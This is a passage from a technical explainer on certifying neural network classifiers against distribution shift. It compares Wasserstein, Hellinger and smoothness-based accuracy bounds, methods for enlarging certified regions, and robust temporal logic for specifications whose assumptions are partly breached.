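| 0.5 | 2.0 | 85.0% |
| 1.41 | 5.6 | 81.4% |
| 5 | 19.7 | 67.3% |
| 10 | 38.3 | 48.7% |
| 20 | 68.3 | 18.7% |

If every photograph had its red doubled and its green halved, accuracy would fall by at most 5.6 points. If this happened to one photograph in ten, ε would be 0.14 and accuracy would fall by at most 0.6 points. Average accuracy therefore provably degrades gracefully, and the guarantee doesn't suddenly stop at any size of shift. However, a tiny shift may still cause a wrong answer on any single photograph.

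For changes in brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues drew the random alteration uniformly from a range of width a. The largest possible loss of accuracy is then ε/a, so it grows in proportion to the size of the change, ε. With a width of 12, accuracy falls by at most 8.3 percentage points per unit of change. One unit of brightness adds the image's mean brightness to every pixel before rescaling.

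Some of their guarantees don't weaken at all. Rotating an image's hues by a random angle, drawn from the whole circle, gives the same mixture of copies whatever the original hue was, so certified accuracy stays at 87.9% however large the hue shift. Keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and setting the others to zero gave 87.1% under any colour shift. In both cases, the shift has no effect because the network never receives the information it changes. These methods suit tasks that don't depend on colour, but they wouldn't work for a classifier that has to distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

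### What the Wasserstein bound leaves out

The colour guarantees are strong because they use the distance between colour settings, not between pixels. With ordinary pixel noise at σ = 0.25, the formula allows a loss of 38 points at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.25 and 68 points at 0.5. Light fog moved a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54 in the earlier example, and the formula gives no guarantee at that distance.

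A bound on the average also lets an attacker leave resistant images alone and use the perturbation budget on vulnerable ones. Kumar and colleagues simulated such an attacker in 2022. Under this attack, an undefended network's accuracy was well below the certified accuracy of their smoothed CIFAR-10 models, so the certified bound is useful for small pixel changes.

They also compared the certified accuracy for colour, hue and brightness shifts with the measured accuracy of two unsmoothed networks under random shifts. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the ordinarily trained network and, for small shifts, reasonably close to that of the network trained on randomly altered images. This comparison doesn't show how far the certified accuracy lies below the smoothed model's own worst-case accuracy, because random shifts are milder than the worst ones and neither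 network was smoothed.

Certifying the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, whereas Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of every image. The method needs less compute because it guarantees nothing about individual inputs.

The main difficulty is that the developer has to choose the type of shift in advance. If no setting of the chosen transformation turns the old image into the new one, the distance between them is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. For example, no colour setting can reproduce blur. Kumar and colleagues leave weather patterns to future work, so these guarantees don't cover fog, which caused some of the largest losses of certified radius in the 2021 tests.

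### A bound for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, found a bound that needs neither random alterations nor access to the network's weights. It uses the network's error rate e on the original distribution and the Hellinger distance ρ between the old and new distributions. If p(z) and q(z) are the old and new probabilities of a labelled input z, then

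ρ² = 1 − Σ √(p(z)q(z)),

where the sum runs over all labelled inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The new error rate is then at most

e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²))√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e).

For a network with an error rate of 5%, the formula gives the following limits.

| Hellinger distance ρ | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
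| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 66.0% |
| 0.88 | 100% |

Whether these limits are loose depends on what the developer knows about the shift. If 10% of the inputs come from a new source that produces none of the old images, ρ is about 0.23 and the formula allows an error rate of 27%, but even a network that got every new image wrong would have an error rate of 14.5%. Another shift of the same size adds no new images but makes the inputs that the network already gets wrong 5.4 times as common. That shift produces the full 27%, so e and ρ alone can't give a tighter limit.

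The Hellinger bound is also loose when only the proportions of the classes change. If two equally common classes shift to 60% and 40%, no input becomes more than 1.2 times as common as before, so an error rate of 5% can't rise above 6%. The Hellinger bound is 10.3%. Weber and colleagues tried 100,000 random changes of this kind on CIFAR-10 and on a set of reviews. The bound held, but there was a clear gap between it and the measured results, partly because random changes may miss the worst case.

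On another test the bound was quite tight. Weber and colleagues coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. The network relied on colour, so it classified every training digit correctly and failed when the colours were swapped. The researchers then mixed colour-swapped digits into the data in varying proportions. When e is 0, the formula reduces to the share of swapped digits, which is also the error rate of a network that gets every swapped digit wrong.

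The method assumes only that the loss has an upper limit, as an error rate does. Weber and colleagues could therefore apply it to language models and to EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier. The guarantees are calculated from a finite test sample and hold with 99% confidence. They call this the first out-of-domain guarantee for ImageNet that rules out any of the possible loss values.

However, the Hellinger distance ignores how far apart two images are. If a new camera brightens every photograph by one level, and no brightened photograph is identical to an old one, ρ is 1 and the guarantee disappears. ρ would also be 1 if the camera produced pure static. Kumar and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for this reason. Weber and colleagues concede that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data remains largely an open problem, so a developer who can compute the limit for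 any given ρ usually can't find out which ρ applies.

### A bound for smooth networks

An earlier method, from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bounds the average loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each input, it searches for the altered version that maximises the loss minus γ times the squared distance from the original, where the developer chooses γ. Let A(γ) be the average of these maximum values. For any shift whose average squared distance is at most ρ (no longer a Hellinger distance), the average loss is then at most

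A(γ) + γρ.

The guaranteed upper limit on the average loss rises linearly with ρ. With γ = 2 and A(γ) = 0.10, a shift of ρ = 0.05 can raise the average loss to at most 0.20. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, every misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so at most 29% of the inputs can be wrong. A larger γ gives a limit that starts lower and rises faster, and the developer can use whichever limit is lowest at each ρ.

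The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum for each input. Sinha and colleagues show that this search is tractable if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, because the function then has a single peak. The search is NP-hard with ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, so they used a smoother activation function. Their condition held for 98% of the MNIST training images. For the other 2%, the search could have stopped at a lower peak, which would make the computed bound too small.

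In Sinha and colleagues' plots, the bound was almost tight near the amount of shift the network had learned to resist, and it was still valid for larger shifts. But the plots leave out a term for the difference between the training sample and the whole population. The researchers warn that the full bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

In 2022, Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with this older one on artificial data. The older bound soon became useless as the shift grew, and it loosened as the networks got larger, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network. But the data were Gaussian clouds, which still overlap after a small shift. The Hellinger bound would have been useless instead if the shifted inputs had not overlapped with the originals.

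The next table summarises the three methods.

| Method | Distance | Must assume | Loosest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Wasserstein | The shift fits a transformation chosen in advance | Large pixel changes |
| Weber and colleagues | Hellinger | The loss has an upper limit | Small changes to every input |
| Sinha and colleagues | Wasserstein, with squared distances | The network and loss are smooth | Large shifts and large networks |

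### Keeping errors away from the declared bound

The simplest way for a developer to extend a guarantee past the declared bound is to verify a larger one. For the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained at 0.4 in 2018, declaring a bound of 0.3 but requiring proofs at 0.4 lowers certified accuracy by 6.9 points, and every image that still has a certificate gets a buffer of 0.1.

Reporting certified accuracy at several perturbation sizes, as in the earlier table for this network, gives a guarantee that weakens in steps. This guarantee is coarser than the curves above, but it covers the worst perturbation of every image and doesn't depend on the average size of a shift.

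*Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) enlarges certified regions by joining them. Overlapping certified balls must share a class, so the prediction is constant throughout their union, and a larger ball around the original image may fit inside that union.

For example, suppose an image has a certified radius of 1, and two points on opposite sides of it, each 0.4 away, have certified radii of 1.3. The certified ball around either point alone guarantees a radius of only 0.9 around the image, so it doesn't improve on the existing certificate. Together, the two balls cover everything within √(1.3² − 0.4²), or about 1.24, of the image, which increases its certified radius by 24%.

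The actual gains were smaller. Cullen and colleagues improved the certificates of over 80% of Tiny-ImageNet images, but the average increase was only 5%. Cullen and Montague report in their slides that the method, combined with training that enlarges certified radii, raised the share of images certified at a given radius by 4 percentage points. They call using more than two extra balls "highly problematic". Each extra ball also needs its own certificate. If that takes as many noisy copies as the original one, two extra balls triple the computation, not counting the search for good centres. A 5% increase, for example from 0.50 to 0.525, is small compared with the distances at which attacks have found errors, and the guarantee still ends just as abruptly at the new edge.

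A certified region can also follow the shape of the data. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy a very small part of the input space. Their result applies to images scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier resists every ℓ2 perturbation up to size ε on a share 1 − δ of these images, then at least a share 1 − δ of some class lies in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of the region where the classifier predicts that class. Here n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 10⁻¹³³. Most of a certified ball therefore probably consists of inputs that never occur in use.

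A certificate can cover larger changes if its region is not limited to a ball. In a two-dimensional example, all inputs of class A lie on the horizontal axis, all inputs of class B lie on the vertical axis, and the classifier chooses the nearer axis. The largest error-free ball around (0.8, 0) has a radius of 0.57. But the classifier also predicts A at (2, 0), (20, 0) and every other point in the wedge around the positive half of the horizontal axis. A certificate for the whole wedge covers large changes along that axis and stops only in directions that lead towards class B.

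Pal and colleagues generalised this to classes that lie close to low-dimensional flat subspaces. Their certified regions have flat faces, whose positions depend on selected training examples. On MNIST, the method certified some perturbations that randomized smoothing could not, but smoothing had other strengths, so they combined the two. The method relies on a strong assumption about the data. A natural shift that moves images along their class's subspace may keep them inside the certified region, but fog or a new lens could move them off the subspace in any direction.

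### Small breaches of an assumption

Engineers who verify control systems usually prove a statement of the form "if the environment meets this assumption, the system meets this guarantee". Tabuada and Neider point out in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2015) that ordinary logic counts such a statement as true whenever the assumption is false. For example, a car might have the specification "if the camera's view is always clear, the car always stays in its lane". One foggy moment makes the assumption false, so the car satisfies the specification even if it leaves its lane and never returns. Similarly, a robustness certificate guarantees nothing about an input outside its region.

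Tabuada and Neider wanted a small breach of the assumption to allow at most a small breach of the guarantee. They started from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and replaced true and false with five truth values. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) lists them: a condition can always hold, fail only finitely often, fail infinitely often, fail almost always, or always fail.

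A specification is then fully satisfied only if the guarantee does at least as well as the assumption on this scale. If the camera's view is unclear at only finitely many moments, the car may leave its lane at only finitely many moments. If the view alternates between clear and unclear forever, the car may keep leaving its lane but must also keep returning to it. The engineer writes the same formula as before and doesn't have to supply any costs or distances.

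Checking such specifications takes more computation. For a formula with ten parts, the upper bound on the size of the automaton that a verifier builds contains a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, instead of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The running time still grows only polynomially with the size of the system. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) reduces the computation by building smaller automata for part of the logic, and *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the same five values to systems that behave randomly.

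This logic measures how often an assumption fails, not by how much. A camera whose images are always one brightness level outside the verified region is in the worst category, while one that produces a million frames of static and then recovers is in the second best. Tabuada and Neider designed the logic for systems with discrete steps and signals that take finitely many values, so it can't directly describe how a neural network's score changes with distance. They mention earlier work that requires a program's output to change in proportion to its input, which is much closer to a Lipschitz bound, but they consider it incomparable with their own.

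An engineer could combine the two kinds of guarantee in a system that processes a stream of images. The temporal specification could use the result of a run-time check on each frame as its assumption, and require the car to return to its lane and stay there once certificates stop failing. The proof would have to cover the rest of the car's control system, including what it does while the network abstains.
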